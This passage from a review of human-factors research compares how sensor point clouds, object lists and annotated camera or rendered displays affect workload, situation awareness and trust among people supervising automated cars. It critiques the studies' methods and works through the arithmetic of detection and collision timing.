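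Ten people provided usable data in the EEG experiment. Their mean NASA-TLX scores were 28.9 for the clear display, 35.4 for the poor one and 37.1 for the mixed one, and the differences were significant (p = 0.008). The mixed display had attractive icons but did not tell the driver what the car was doing. Participants rated it almost as easy to understand as the clear display, at 74.9 against 79.8 out of 100, but it caused at least as much load as the poor one.

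The EEG averages pointed in the expected direction, with the strongest alpha waves and the weakest theta waves for the clear display, but the differences were far from significant (p = 0.58 and p = 0.83). These results don't establish that a questionnaire is more sensitive than EEG, because the degrees of freedom in Liu's tests correspond to 40 questionnaire scores per display, four from each person, but only ten EEG values. Treating one person's four answers as independent also overstates the strength of the questionnaire result. The EEG window ran from ten seconds before the driver switched on the automation to ten seconds after, but the simulated drive began to fade out five seconds after the switch, so only about a quarter of the recording can show the driver working out whether the car had taken over.

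A second experiment with 24 people used heart and skin measures. The clear display produced the highest heart-rate variability and the smallest skin responses, both signs of lower load, and the differences were significant. NASA-TLX scores showed the same pattern. Heart and skin measures therefore seem more promising than EEG for comparing displays, but this experiment also had more than twice as many people as the EEG experiment. Liu notes that other researchers found EEG more sensitive than heart measures in a flight simulator, and recommends combining several measures.

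In all of these experiments, people took a few seconds to work out whether the automation was on. Nobody had to spot a pedestrian that the car had missed, so the results apply more to status icons than to displays of the surroundings.

### Testing what the driver has noticed

A display that keeps mental load low is of little use if the driver misses a pedestrian. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) directly tests drivers' awareness of what is happening around them. Researchers freeze a simulation at unexpected moments, blank the screens and ask about the three levels of situation awareness, with questions such as where a pedestrian was, whether the car was slowing down and what would have happened next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. The method can reveal what a driver has missed, but the freezes interrupt the drive, the answers depend on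 short-term memory, and researchers can't freeze real traffic. Drivers may also start watching for the things they were last asked about.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves. It groups their answers into three parts and combines them as

SART = understanding − (demand − supply),

where demand is how much attention the situation required and supply is how much the person had to give. It is quick and works on real roads. But the score mixes awareness with workload, and people cannot report what they have failed to notice. The driver who never saw the pallet on the motorway might give an excellent rating.

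Liu's online study shows how far a rating can drift from a test. After each picture, participants answered five questions, including whether the car was steering and whether it had detected the vehicle ahead. If they claimed to understand the display, they received a score of

correct share × (1 − time needed ÷ longest time measured).

People who said they did not understand the display scored zero. Scores correlated only weakly with how easy people said the display was (0.25, where 1 would mean the same ranking). For the BMW display, people with little experience of driver assistance scored 0.32 on average, and experienced users scored 0.45. But the less experienced group rated the display slightly easier, at 0.71 against 0.67.

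The formula has a drawback for safety because a fast response can make up for a missed answer. If the longest time is 20 seconds, someone who gets all five answers right after 8 seconds scores 0.6, and so does someone who gets four right after 5 seconds. The missed question might have been whether the car was steering. It would be better to judge a display for supervising drivers on speed and correctness separately.

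### When there is too little to do

Lower mental load is usually better for reading a display, but supervision as a whole can demand too little of the driver, a problem known as underload. A driver with almost nothing to do for an hour may start thinking about something else. A low workload score can therefore mean that the display is easy to use or that the driver has stopped checking the road.

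In two studies summarised by Liu, self-ratings alone would have missed a change that appeared in other measurements. In a study on real roads, Stapel and colleagues (2019) found that experienced users of automation felt less load when supervising it than when driving manually, but an objective measure showed more load, especially in complex traffic. These drivers may have been working hard at monitoring without noticing the effort. Figalová and colleagues (2024) found no difference in felt load between manual and Level 2 driving, but EEG data suggested that drivers paid less attention to the road when the automation was on.

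The driving simulation by Jeevanandam and Jain offers weaker, indirect support. Their model assumed that people would rely on the automation when workload, among other things, crossed a personal threshold. Workload affected the predicted reliance of only one of the 16 participants, and the researchers suspect that monitoring alone did not create enough workload. The simulated car was Level 3 and never made a mistake, although participants didn't know this and were told to stay ready to take control.

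A display can be worth some extra mental load. Liu describes an experiment by Kunze and colleagues (2019) in which a display showed how uncertain the automation was. People had to look at it more often, found it more mentally demanding and felt uneasy, but they also answered situation-awareness questions better and kept a larger safety margin when they took over. They had another task to solve during the drive, which makes them closer to fallback drivers than to supervisors. Still, someone comparing displays by workload scores alone would have rejected this one, even though it made takeovers safer.

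## What untrained people can recognise in point clouds and object lists

A point cloud can help a driver check the car only if the driver can tell what the dots represent. Robotics researchers and vision scientists have tested whether untrained people can do this, though none of the participants were supervising a car. Anyone can read the word "pedestrian" in an object list, but the driver still has to work out where that pedestrian is and whether they are in danger.

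### Industrial objects drawn as dots or cubes

Operators who dismantle nuclear sites with robots may have to work from 3D scans when a camera picture is poor or missing. Bremner (2022), in *Robots for nuclear environments*, therefore tested online how well 240 people could identify scanned scale models of industrial equipment. A depth camera had moved around each model, so the scans covered every side. Each participant saw twelve scenes with three or four partly overlapping objects and chose the answers from a picture of all the possible objects.

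Six groups of 40 people saw the same scenes drawn in different ways. Three groups saw point clouds with all the points, every eighth point or every 35th point. The other three saw voxels (small cubes on a 3D grid) in three sizes. Everyone saw some scenes in their original colours and others in plain green. Everyone also saw both still and rotating scenes.

The effects of drawing style, colour and motion all depended on one another (three-way interaction, p < 0.001). For the point clouds, the comparisons came out as follows:

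| Points shown | Rotating instead of static, green | Rotating instead of static, coloured | Coloured instead of green, static | Coloured instead of green, rotating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Better | Worse | Better, by far the clearest colour effect | Worse |
| Every eighth | Better | No clear difference | Better | Worse |
| Every 35th | Better | Better | No clear difference | Better |

The direction of some of these effects can be inferred only by combining several published comparisons. When only every eighth point was shown, for example, recognition differed significantly between rotating green and rotating coloured objects (p = 0.004). People recognised rotating green objects better than static coloured ones, and rotation made no clear difference to the coloured ones, so colour must have made the rotating objects harder to recognise.

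In the researchers' own comparisons, colour helped most when the point cloud was dense and static, which contradicts their conclusion that it helped only when the objects also moved. Motion is the more dependable aid, as it improved recognition in four of the six conditions and at every density when the objects were green.

Adding points did not always help recognition. Static coloured objects became easier to recognise as the density rose, but static green ones were about equally hard at all three densities. People recognised rotating coloured objects better in the sparsest cloud than in the densest, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

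People usually recognised objects less well from medium or large voxels than from point clouds, but in many comparisons they did about as well with the smallest voxels as with point clouds. If a display based on occupancy, the approach Waabi is developing, drew filled space as large blocks, drivers might see that something was there without being able to tell what it was.

### Why motion helps

On a flat screen, the dots from the front and back of a chair appear side by side, and viewers can't tell them apart in a still, all-green picture. When the chair turns, the front and back dots move differently, which creates the impression of a solid shape. Psychologists call this the kinetic depth effect.

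Suppose an object turns around a vertical axis and the viewer is far enough away to ignore perspective. A dot at distance r from the axis and at angle θ from the line of sight has the sideways position x = r sin θ and lies z = r cos θ in front of the axis. If the object turns at the rate ω, the dot's sideways speed is

dx/dt = ωr cos θ = ωz.

A dot's speed on the screen is proportional to its depth relative to the axis of rotation. At 100 degrees (1.75 radians) per second, a dot 20 centimetres in front of the axis moves sideways at 35 centimetres per second, and a dot 20 centimetres behind it moves equally fast the other way. The visual system can recover the shape from these differences in motion without colour, which fits the improvement for green objects at every density.

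People can recognise rotating objects from few points. In *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (Fu, Kellman and Lu, 2025), 55 people viewed single objects made of black dots, rotating at 100 degrees per second. After three seconds they chose one of ten names, such as chair, piano or person. They were right 86% of the time with about 205 points and at most 95% with denser clouds, while guessing would have given 10%. Another 47 people saw the objects upside down and did worse, but still much better than chance. Every object rotated, so it is unclear from these results how much the motion helped.

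### From a rotating object to a street

The lidar records about 22 points from the pedestrian 40 metres ahead of the car, roughly a ninth as many as in the sparsest cloud in that experiment. These points come only from the side facing the car, whereas both experiments used points from all around the object.

The car's own movement produces little of the rotation that helped participants. The pedestrian is 2.5 metres to the right of the car's path, at an angle of 3.6 degrees. After one second at 50 km/h, the car is about 26 metres away and the angle is 5.5 degrees, so the car's view of the pedestrian has turned by about 2 degrees, compared with 100 degrees for the objects in the experiment. The pedestrian's swinging legs may help more, although the laser hits different parts of the body in each sweep.

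Participants also had more time to look than a driver has. They watched each object for three seconds, while the car reaches the pedestrian in 2.9 seconds and the driver has to spend most of that time looking at the road. The experimental objects stood alone or in small groups on a plain background, but the driver sees the pedestrian's 22 points among those from parked cars, hedges and walls.

Participants could also see a list of possible answers. Someone unsure whether a shape is a lamp or a person can compare it with both words, but a driver on the street has no such list. The objects that a detector is most likely to miss may also be ones the driver doesn't expect.

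In some ways the driver's task is easier. A narrow, upright cluster at the kerb is probably a person or a post, and the driver can use the street scene to guess which. Drivers could also improve over months of use, which neither experiment tested. To avoid the pallet on the motorway, the driver only needs to know that something solid is in the lane. Recognition scores may therefore underestimate how useful a point cloud is for avoiding obstacles. However, a low clump of dots can also be harmless cardboard, and braking hard for it at 110 km/h is risky.

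### Turning a row of numbers into a danger

The pedestrian's row in the object list gives a position 40 metres ahead and 2.5 metres to the right, and a speed of 1.4 m/s towards the lane. To find this person through the windscreen, the driver has to turn the two distances into a direction, 3.6 degrees to the right, or about two fingers' width at arm's length. If two people are there but the list has only one pedestrian row, the driver also has to work out which one the car has missed.

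Judging the danger takes more arithmetic. The pedestrian reaches the car's path after

2.5 m ÷ 1.4 m/s ≈ 1.8 s.

If the path is 1.8 metres wide, they leave it on the far side after

(2.5 m + 1.8 m) ÷ 1.4 m/s ≈ 3.1 s.

The car arrives after 2.9 seconds, so it would hit the pedestrian if neither changed speed. If the pedestrian were walking at 1.6 m/s, they would leave the car's path after 2.7 seconds, just before it arrived. A change of 0.2 m/s in one cell of the table can therefore be the difference between a collision and a near miss, and no driver can do this calculation for several rows while watching traffic. On a street plan with arrows for speed, the driver could see that the two paths cross, but the timing would still be hard to judge.

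The confidence value is probably easy to misread as well. A driver might take 0.86 as the probability that the car will brake, rather than the probability that the object is a pedestrian.

Ecological interface design, an approach to displays for complex technical systems, recommends combining measurements into pictures that reflect what the system is doing, instead of showing the individual values. In *Towards User Transparency of a Vehicle's Driving Behavior*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that seeing the detailed values from every sensor in a complex system would overwhelm users. They support combining the information by citing work by Burns and colleagues (2008) on displays for nuclear process control.

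Brandt and colleagues applied the idea to passengers of a driverless vehicle that had stopped and called a remote assistant. In virtual reality, they compared coloured paths and other abstract graphics with plain text and with a combination of the two. The paths were teal when the automation was active, yellow where it had detected a problem and grey for alternatives that the assistant had to assess. Their extended abstract gives no figures for how well passengers understood each version, so it explains the reasons for the design but provides little evidence that the graphics work better.

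The argument also applies better to passengers than to supervising drivers. The researchers want a display that "needs no evaluation by the user", but a supervising driver's task is to evaluate the car. When software combines a camera result and a lidar result into one symbol, the driver can no longer see when the two results conflict, which might be the first sign of trouble. A supervising driver may need a simple picture that still shows such conflicts.

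### Showing where the radar is uncertain

Some designers have tried to convey the state of the sensors without showing their measurements. In *Spatial Visualization of Sensor Information for Automated Vehicles*, Yan, Baumann and colleagues (2019) drew the areas covered by a car's front and rear radars as triangles on a picture of the road, green when the radar was certain and red when it was uncertain. They compared this display with one that showed only a tick or a cross for each radar and with one that gave no radar information.

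Seventeen licensed drivers took part at a monitor and keyboard, and the analysis included 15 of them. They watched 15-second videos of a car approaching an obstacle on a two-lane country road. Some videos showed no other traffic, and others showed either an oncoming car or a car behind starting to overtake. After each video, they saw one of the displays and chose whether the car should stop, go around the obstacle or hand over control to them. Each person made 108 choices.

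| Display | Average time to choose |
|---|---|
| No radar information | 1.84 s |
| Tick or cross | 2.98 s |
| Coloured areas, with the tick or cross | 4.36 s |

Participants took 2.5 seconds longer with the display that had coloured areas than with the one that had no radar information. At 100 km/h, the speed in the videos, a car travels about 70 metres in that time. But the display with coloured areas also showed the ticks and crosses, so people had more to read, and the experiment cannot show how long the areas alone would take. The participants were not driving, so they may have taken more time than they would on the road.

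With the coloured areas, people chose to take over more often than they did without radar information, and chose to go around the obstacle less often than with either of the other displays. Choices seemed to change most when one radar's reading was certain and the other's was not, but Yan and colleagues had too few trials of each kind to test this.

More takeovers are good only if people take over at the right moments. An uncertain rear radar matters when the car is about to pull out in front of someone, and much less when the road behind is empty. The researchers counted how often people chose each action but did not score whether it suited the traffic. They found no significant differences in trust, acceptance or usability. With 15 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference, but its results don't support the idea that a more detailed sensor display increases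 trust.

### The case for raw data

The best argument for a raw sensor display is that it can show an object the detector missed, which is why engineers use sensor pictures for diagnosis. According to Digital Trends, the self-driving company Drive.ai used 3D data views, annotated data sets and interactive simulations in product development, and a display to reassure passengers. Engineers who study a recording can stop it, rotate the scene and compare the points with the detector's output.

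A driver who sees only the point cloud can recognise a pedestrian without knowing that the car has missed them. To reveal the error, the display has to show the points and the car's detections together.

In daylight, a driver looking through the windscreen sees the pedestrian in far more detail than 22 dots can show. Raw data are more useful when a sensor detects something the driver cannot see.

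People would also have to recognise objects that the software gets wrong. Some evidence suggests they might, because people and neural networks seem to rely on different features. *3D shape recognition in humans and deep neural networks* (Fu, Tjan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on blocky, Lego-like versions of point clouds, which preserved the overall shape of objects but disrupted the surface details. People's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, while that of a network trained on point clouds fell from 90% to 54%. Scrambling the parts of the objects made recognition much worse for people but not for the network. A detector that relies on local details might therefore miss a pedestrian carrying a mattress whom a person could still recognise from the overall shape.

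The later experiments by Fu and colleagues weaken this argument. With moderately large blocks, a network of the same type was right 96% of the time and people were right 84% of the time. With the largest blocks, the network scored 74% and people 67%. On clouds of about 205 points, people scored 86% and this network only 49%, but a newer network scored 87%. The older network also improved to 83% when the researchers added steps that gradually reduce the number of points, which makes it rely more on the overall shape. People's advantage on sparse shapes therefore depends on which network they are compared with. None of these networks was a detector used in a car, and nobody has shown how often a driver would recognise the objects that a current detector misses.

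A display could show only the points that don't belong to any listed object. The pallet might then appear as an isolated clump in the lane, so the driver would not have to search the whole cloud. But the software would have to filter out the road surface, hedges and spray from other cars, and if it filtered out too much, the pallet would disappear again.

### The missing comparison with annotated views

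No published experiment seems to have compared raw sensor data with annotated views among supervising drivers. The closest test used remote drivers, who steered the vehicle themselves and had no annotated view. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, had 18 people, mostly students, steer a car-sized vehicle around a course 40 metres long in a car park. Thirteen of them had little or no experience of remote driving. They had to park, make a tight turn, avoid an obstacle and stop at a line, using each of these views once:

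- video from a front camera and two side cameras;
- a lidar point cloud, seen from above and behind the vehicle;
- the front video together with a lidar view from directly above.

The point clouds were somewhat processed. Software removed the ground points to avoid overloading the drivers and coloured the remaining points by distance. All three views also showed where the vehicle would go at the current steering angle.

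The combined view scored 34.6 out of 100 on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, significantly lower than the lidar view (p = 0.01). Participants also found it much more usable than lidar alone (p ≤ 0.0001) and completed the course faster with it (p = 0.046). It also did better than the camera view, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.043). These drivers therefore benefited from the point cloud when they also had video to help them interpret it. However, the two lidar views had different viewpoints, so part of the advantage over lidar alone may have come from the overhead viewpoint.

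Earlier results on combined and overhead views were less favourable. Kuczma and colleagues cite an early robot experiment by Keskinpala and Adams in which combining video with depth data increased workload and reduced performance. They also cite a study by Boker and Lanir in which 150 online participants watched without driving and sometimes found it harder to notice important features from above. Kuczma and colleagues think their own result differed because it involved active control of a real vehicle. If they are right, the benefit may not carry over to supervising drivers, who watch most of the time and steer only when something goes wrong. In their review of remote-driving studies, they also include Kremer and colleagues' simulated display, built from a map and an object list, but do not report how many people took part.

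Point clouds can also have advantages unrelated to recognising objects. In *Vision in Action* (2025), eight people controlled a robot through a virtual-reality headset, with either a point cloud or ordinary stereo video. They were slightly slower with the point cloud, but it caused less motion sickness, and six of the eight preferred it. Drivers who glance at a dashboard screen are unlikely to benefit from the reduced motion sickness, because they don't wear a headset.

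## What people understand from annotated camera views and rendered scenes

An annotated camera view shows the pedestrian, whom the lidar records as 22 dots, as a filmed person in a coloured outline, which a driver can recognise without training. A rendered scene is just as easy to read. But recognising the figure only tells the driver what the car has detected. A supervising driver also needs to know what the car will do about the pedestrian and what the driver has to do in the meantime, such as keeping both hands on the wheel. A display can convey one of these well and another poorly, so a driver may see that the car has detected the pedestrian without knowing whether it will brake.

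Most experiments on these displays put people in the role of passengers. Only one experiment described here, from Delft, recruited people because they had used Level 2 systems. It dealt with the controls and the driver's duties rather than with objects on the road.

### What the car has detected

Colley and colleagues tested three versions of a simulated city ride with 32 online passengers, who rated their own situation awareness on the SART questionnaire. The average rating was 16.3 without marks, 16.9 when a tablet showed moving objects and signposts in colour, and 19.6 when the same colours lay directly on the objects. The last version scored significantly higher than the other two. The tablet contained the same information, so people seem to have benefited mainly from not having to match a separate display with the street.

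The marks also affected how well participants thought the car recognised signposts. They rated it lower when the windscreen marked only moving objects than when it marked signposts too, although the ride was the same. This supports the researchers' assumption that viewers think the car has not detected objects that are unmarked. Leaving signposts unmarked to avoid clutter may therefore make the car seem less capable than it is. However, participants also gave low ratings when nothing was marked, so some may have been unwilling to credit the car with an ability they could not see.

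For the one question that had a correct answer, participants estimated how far away the car detected objects. The correct distance was 35 metres for both moving and static objects. Estimates averaged about 30 metres for moving objects and 35 metres for static ones, and the type of display made no significant difference.

In that simulation, the colours covered every object perfectly. For a second experiment, the researchers filmed a real ride through the centre of Ulm and used a neural network to colour the objects, which produced mistakes and flickering. Another 41 people watched the three-and-a-half-minute film with and without the colours. Their awareness ratings rose from 16.6 to 21.0 with the colours (p = 0.002). The article gives the effect size as r = 0.53, but this figure matches the average gain divided by its standard deviation, so it means a gain of about half a standard deviation.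 Ratings of mental effort barely changed, from 8.1 without the colours to 8.9 with them.

On average, these participants also rated the car's recognition more highly with the colours than without, even though the colours exposed its mistakes. One participant instead realised "how bad the recognition still works" and admitted to having trusted the car too much without the colours. Supervising drivers would need to recognise the car's limits as this participant did.

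In *Catch My Drift*, Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018) tested situation awareness with a version of SAGAT and also asked for ratings. The 32 participants sat at a steering wheel that had no effect while the simulated car drove itself through a 3D city projected around them. The windscreen display outlined possible hazards in yellow and direct threats in red. Arrows on the road pointed out traffic approaching an intersection, a bar marked where the car would stop after braking hard, and small panels showed the traffic rules and the right of way.

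Each person took four drives of about three minutes. The display was either the full version or one with only basic items such as speed and route, and the weather was either clear or so foggy that nothing was visible beyond about 50 metres. The drives froze at critical moments, such as when a child ran into the road, and people answered questions including how many pedestrians were there and why the car had just slowed down.

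| Visibility | Correct with the full display | Correct with basic items only | Difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 50% | 0.74 |
| Fog | 65% | 39% | 1.13 |

These large improvements show that people can learn something about the traffic from annotations. However, the test favoured the display in some ways. One question was about the directions from which other cars were entering an intersection, which the arrows showed. The researchers also did not deduct points for reporting threats that were not there, so a display that made people suspicious of more objects could only raise their scores. They assumed a highly reliable car, so the questions were about hazards in the traffic and not mistakes by the car.

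Participants also rated their own awareness after each drive. Without the full display, people with higher ratings tended to have higher test scores (a correlation of 0.38, and 0.58 in fog). With it, there was no significant correlation, and in clear weather people who thought they had perceived more tended to score slightly lower. Some of this may be chance, because there were only 32 participants and dozens of correlations. But the results suggest that a good display can make people feel well informed whether or not they are. This is a problem for the Ulm experiments, which measured awareness only by self-rating.

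### Boxes, coloured shapes or both

Software can mark a pedestrian by drawing a box around them or by colouring every pixel it assigns to them. If the pedestrian at the kerb is holding a child's hand, a single box around both doesn't show whether the car has detected the child. With colouring, a child the car has missed stays uncoloured. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about groups of pedestrians. They expected coloured shapes to help people understand the car better than boxes would.

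In one study, 114 people were asked to imagine being remote assistants. Each watched seven simulated front-camera videos in which a driverless car stopped, for example at a construction site or in front of a crowd of pedestrians. One group saw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, another saw the vehicles and pedestrians coloured in, a third saw both boxes and colouring, and a fourth saw plain video.

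The marks had no measurable effect on understanding. Average ratings of how understandable and predictable the car was, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.18 with boxes, 3.17 with coloured shapes, 3.08 with both and 3.13 with plain video (p = 0.41). Ratings of situation awareness did not differ significantly in any of the seven scenes.

The researchers suggest several reasons. The situations were fairly ordinary, nobody had told participants how to interpret the marks, and the videos ended when the car stopped, so there was nothing for an assistant to do. The marks were also always correct. Someone who sees a truck blocking the road learns little from an outline around it. An annotation is probably informative only when an object is hard to see or the car has got something wrong.

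The two kinds of marks may also have been more alike than the researchers intended, because both showed what the software had detected without explaining why. The researchers call the coloured shapes "saliency maps" and argue that these explain why the software recognised an object. But colouring a whole pedestrian shows which pixels the software assigned to the person, not which of them led it to recognise one.

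The only significant result was for complacency, a person's attitude to their responsibility for checking the automation. The four groups differed overall (p = 0.042), but the effect was small and no two groups differed significantly from each other. The direction of the effect is also unclear. Brandt and colleagues write that complacency was lowest with coloured shapes, but their table gives this group the highest average, 3.14 compared with 2.75 for boxes. Designers can't base a choice between boxes and colours on this result. The questionnaire also recorded only attitudes, and the study didn't measure whether people checked the car less.

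The amount of annotation may matter more than its shape. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) summarises an experiment in which Currano and colleagues (2021) compared a minimal head-up display with a complex one and with none. The results varied with how much was happening in the scene and with people's driving style, and Currano and colleagues concluded that the display should adapt to both. If a display marked fewer objects in some scenes than in others, a supervising driver would find it even harder to tell whether the car had missed an unmarked pedestrian.

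### What the car is going to do

In their own 2022 experiment, Colley and colleagues went beyond detection and also showed people what the car expected and planned. They recruited 216 people in the United States, who watched a filmed ride through Ulm online and imagined being passengers. A simulated windscreen display could show three layers:

- detection, with colours on people, vehicles and signposts;
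- prediction, with circles above pedestrians to show whether they were likely to cross, and arrows for the expected paths of other vehicles;
- the car's own planned path, also drawn as arrows.

Eight groups of about 27 people each saw a different combination of layers, with one group seeing none. Neural networks produced the colours and the circles, and the researchers drew the arrows by hand. People judged the predictions worst. The table's last column is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

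| Rating | Without predictions | With predictions | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1–20) | 9.9 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Too many visualisations (1–7) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| The car recognises all pedestrians (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Quality of steering (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.3 |

The last two rows are surprising because everyone watched the same film, and the predictions did not affect how the car recognised pedestrians or steered. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which seeing a wrong prediction lowered people's opinion of the car's other abilities. They also suggest that the circles made people compare the car's predictions with their own, which would explain the higher workload.

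This comparison is an unwelcome chore for a passenger, but it is close to what a supervising driver is supposed to do. If the circle above the pedestrian at the kerb indicates that they will stay there, but the driver sees them step off, the driver has found a mistake before the car acts on it. Catching such mistakes might justify the extra workload. The experiment can't settle whether it does, because nobody asked participants which predictions were wrong.

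No layer had a significant effect on how clear people found the car's next action, not even the planned path, which might be expected to show it most directly. The path's effect on how well people thought they understood the reasons for the car's behaviour depended on the colours (p = 0.023). The path made the reasons seem clearer when objects were coloured and less clear when they were not. This may be because the colours help viewers see what the car is responding to. If the arrows bend left around a cyclist, for example, viewers have to look for the cause of the bend unless the cyclist is marked.

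The passengers in the 2018 simulation reported more success. In clear weather, they rated their ability to predict the car's behaviour at 5.0 out of 7 with the full display and 4.0 without it. In fog, the ratings were 5.1 and 3.3. The display showed particular actions, with a panel that read "yield" or "drive" at intersections and the bar that marked the stopping point. Such messages may be easier to use than a coloured path, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure. These are also self-ratings, and the same passengers' ratings did not match their test scores when the display was on.

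### What the driver has to do

A display can show the road and the car's plans well without telling drivers what they must do. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding*, reviewed 23 instrument displays for Level 2 driving from 20 car brands. They note that these cars do not always remind drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and that some show a message only after the driver has let go.

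The researchers then designed 45 still pictures of an instrument display, combining three ways of drawing the distance to the car ahead, five ways of drawing the lanes or the steering, and three versions of the reminder. Each of 1,080 people who had used Level 2 systems saw one picture online. They answered whether the driver had to keep their hands on the wheel most of the time, and who was controlling the speed and the steering.

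| Reminder | Correct answers about hands on the wheel |
|---|---|
| Icon of hands on a wheel, with the text "Keep hands on steering wheel" | 94.4% |
| Icon only | 87.8% |
| None | 82.5% |

If equal numbers saw each version, about 20 of the 360 people shown the icon and text failed to give the correct answer, compared with 44 of 360 shown the icon alone and 63 of 360 shown no reminder. These figures probably overstate how well all three versions work, because the survey's introduction had given everyone the correct answer a few minutes earlier, that Level 2 drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

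The display without a reminder may also have misled some participants. All 45 pictures included a small symbol for steering assistance that showed a wheel without hands. Kim and colleagues suspect that drivers can take such a symbol as permission to let go of the wheel. The reminder may therefore have helped partly by correcting this impression.

Neither the way the display drew the distance to the car ahead nor the way it drew the lanes significantly affected people's understanding of who was controlling the speed or the steering. Their answers varied widely, which the researchers interpret as confusion about how the car and the driver share the work. The wording of the answer options may also have contributed, since "the car is partly performing this driving task" and "both car and driver are jointly performing" it can describe the same situation.

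A short written instruction therefore seems safer than a picture for a duty that the driver must not misunderstand. The display would have to change the text whenever the requirement changed, for example in a car that allows hands-free driving on motorways but not elsewhere, as the newer UN rules permit. Someone who understands the rule when looking at a still picture may still not follow it after an hour on the motorway.

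### Trusting the picture and checking the car

Many of these experiments also measured trust. A display that raises trust does not necessarily help people supervise, because a convincing picture can raise trust without showing anything about how well the car detects objects.

Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, seated 30 people in a parked Volkswagen and projected films of city drives onto the wall in front of it. A simulated head-up display showed a miniature world (a rendered scene of the street), a cartoon chauffeur who looked towards hazards, or only the turn indicators. After each ride, people rated the car as safer with the miniature world than with the indicators (3.0 against 2.4, p = 0.002). Trust did not differ significantly in these ratings, but it did when people compared all three displays at the end (p < 0.001 for the miniature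 world against the indicators). By then, they could probably guess what the researchers were interested in. Of the 30 people, 18 chose the miniature world as the display they wanted in their own car.

The researchers had driven the filmed car themselves and animated the miniature world to match the films. The picture that made people feel safer therefore contained no information about any car's detection software.

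Even hearing about a display can raise trust. Before the drives in the 2018 simulation, Lindemann and colleagues asked participants how far they would trust an automated car, introduced the idea of an explanatory display, and asked again about a car that had one. Expected trust was 0.86 standard deviations higher for good weather and 0.81 higher for bad weather. Riding with the actual display later raised trust by 0.66 standard deviations in clear weather and 0.95 in fog, so the idea raised trust about as much as the experience did. The researchers had seen the same pattern in an earlier survey, where they suspected that some people had given the answer they thought was wanted.

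In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), Colley, Jansen and colleagues used ratings of this kind to adjust the display. On three consecutive days, 74 people rode online as passengers in a simulated Level 4 car. For some of them, a program adjusted 16 settings, such as the transparency and size of the marks, after each 33-second ride on the first day to find the combination with the best ratings for trust, perceived safety, mental workload and other measures. The researchers then randomly chose whose display the program would keep adjusting on the next two days and whose would stay as it was.

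With continued adjustment, workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20 over the three days, and trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5. Workload fell significantly more than in the group whose display stayed the same (p = 0.021). The change in trust over time did not differ significantly between the groups, so the small rise is weak evidence that the adjustments increased trust. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure actual safety, objective situation awareness or takeovers. None of the program's goals depended on how often the car was right, so it would adjust the display to raise trust even if the car missed pedestrians.

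The next table shows trust ratings alongside results on questions that had correct answers. The trust scales differ, so ratings can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | Comparison | Trust | Questions with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues, 2021, simulation | Colours on all objects / no marks | 5.17 / 4.29 (p = 0.051) | No clear difference in estimated detection distance |
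| Colley and colleagues, 2021, real film | Colours on all objects / no marks | 3.32 / 3.31 | None |
| Lindemann and colleagues, clear weather | Full / basic display | 5.53 / 4.62 | 70% / 50% correct |
| Haeuslschmid and colleagues, after each ride | Miniature world / indicators | 2.9 / 2.4 (not significant) | None |
| Colley and colleagues, 2022 | Planned path / no path | 3.11 / 3.54 | None |
| Brandt and colleagues | Coloured shapes / plain video | 3.20 / 3.23 (not significant) | None |
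| Kim and colleagues | Icon and text / no reminder | No effect | 94.4% / 82.5% correct |

Trust and tested understanding rose together only in the 2018 simulation. In the Delft survey, people understood their duty better but did not trust the car more. In the 2022 experiment, showing the planned path lowered trust (p = 0.001), although the 2026 article cites that experiment as finding the opposite. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people understood.

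Higher trust can also make people watch less. Haeuslschmid and colleagues cite a finding by Hergeth and colleagues that people who reported more trust in the automation monitored it less often. One passenger in the 2021 simulation felt safer and more in control with the marks, and recalled that without them "I was alert at every encounter". A supervising driver needs that alertness, even though a passenger may be glad to lose it.

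Two earlier experiments, both summarised by Colley and colleagues, also found that greater trust did not mean better driver performance. Koo and colleagues gave people in a partly automated car messages about how the car was acting, why, or both. The "why" messages alone produced the most trust, but people drove most safely with both. In a study by Helldin and colleagues, people who saw how uncertain the automation was trusted it less but took over more quickly.

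It is harder to tell when people trust a car too much. Colley and colleagues interpreted their 2022 results as a sign of overtrust, because people who saw no layers rated the car about as highly as, or more highly than, those who saw its imperfect perception. They thought these people probably didn't know enough about automated cars to justify their trust. This interpretation is plausible, but the halo effect and the clutter could explain much of the pattern. The researchers also could not compare trust with the car's reliability, because the networks that produced the marks had no part in driving the filmed car.

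A better test would compare drives in which the car detects every pedestrian with drives in which it misses some. If the display calibrates trust, people using it should trust the car less in the drives with misses, and they should notice more of the missed pedestrians than people without the display. None of the experiments in the table made this comparison.

Such a test would also have to let people look away, because a display can improve understanding and still make supervision worse. Suppose drivers without a display watch the road 90% of the time and, while watching, notice 70% of the pedestrians that the car has missed. They notice

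0.90 × 0.70 = 63%

of them overall. Now suppose a display raises the second figure to 80%, but drivers trust the car more and watch the road only 75% of the time. They then notice

0.75 × 0.80 = 60%.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the display helps only if drivers keep watching the road at least 79% of the time.

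## Adding sensor data to the camera picture when visibility is poor

Annotations should help most when people can hardly see the objects themselves, as in fog or on blurred video. In the 2018 simulation by Lindemann and colleagues, the full windscreen display improved test scores more in fog than in clear weather.

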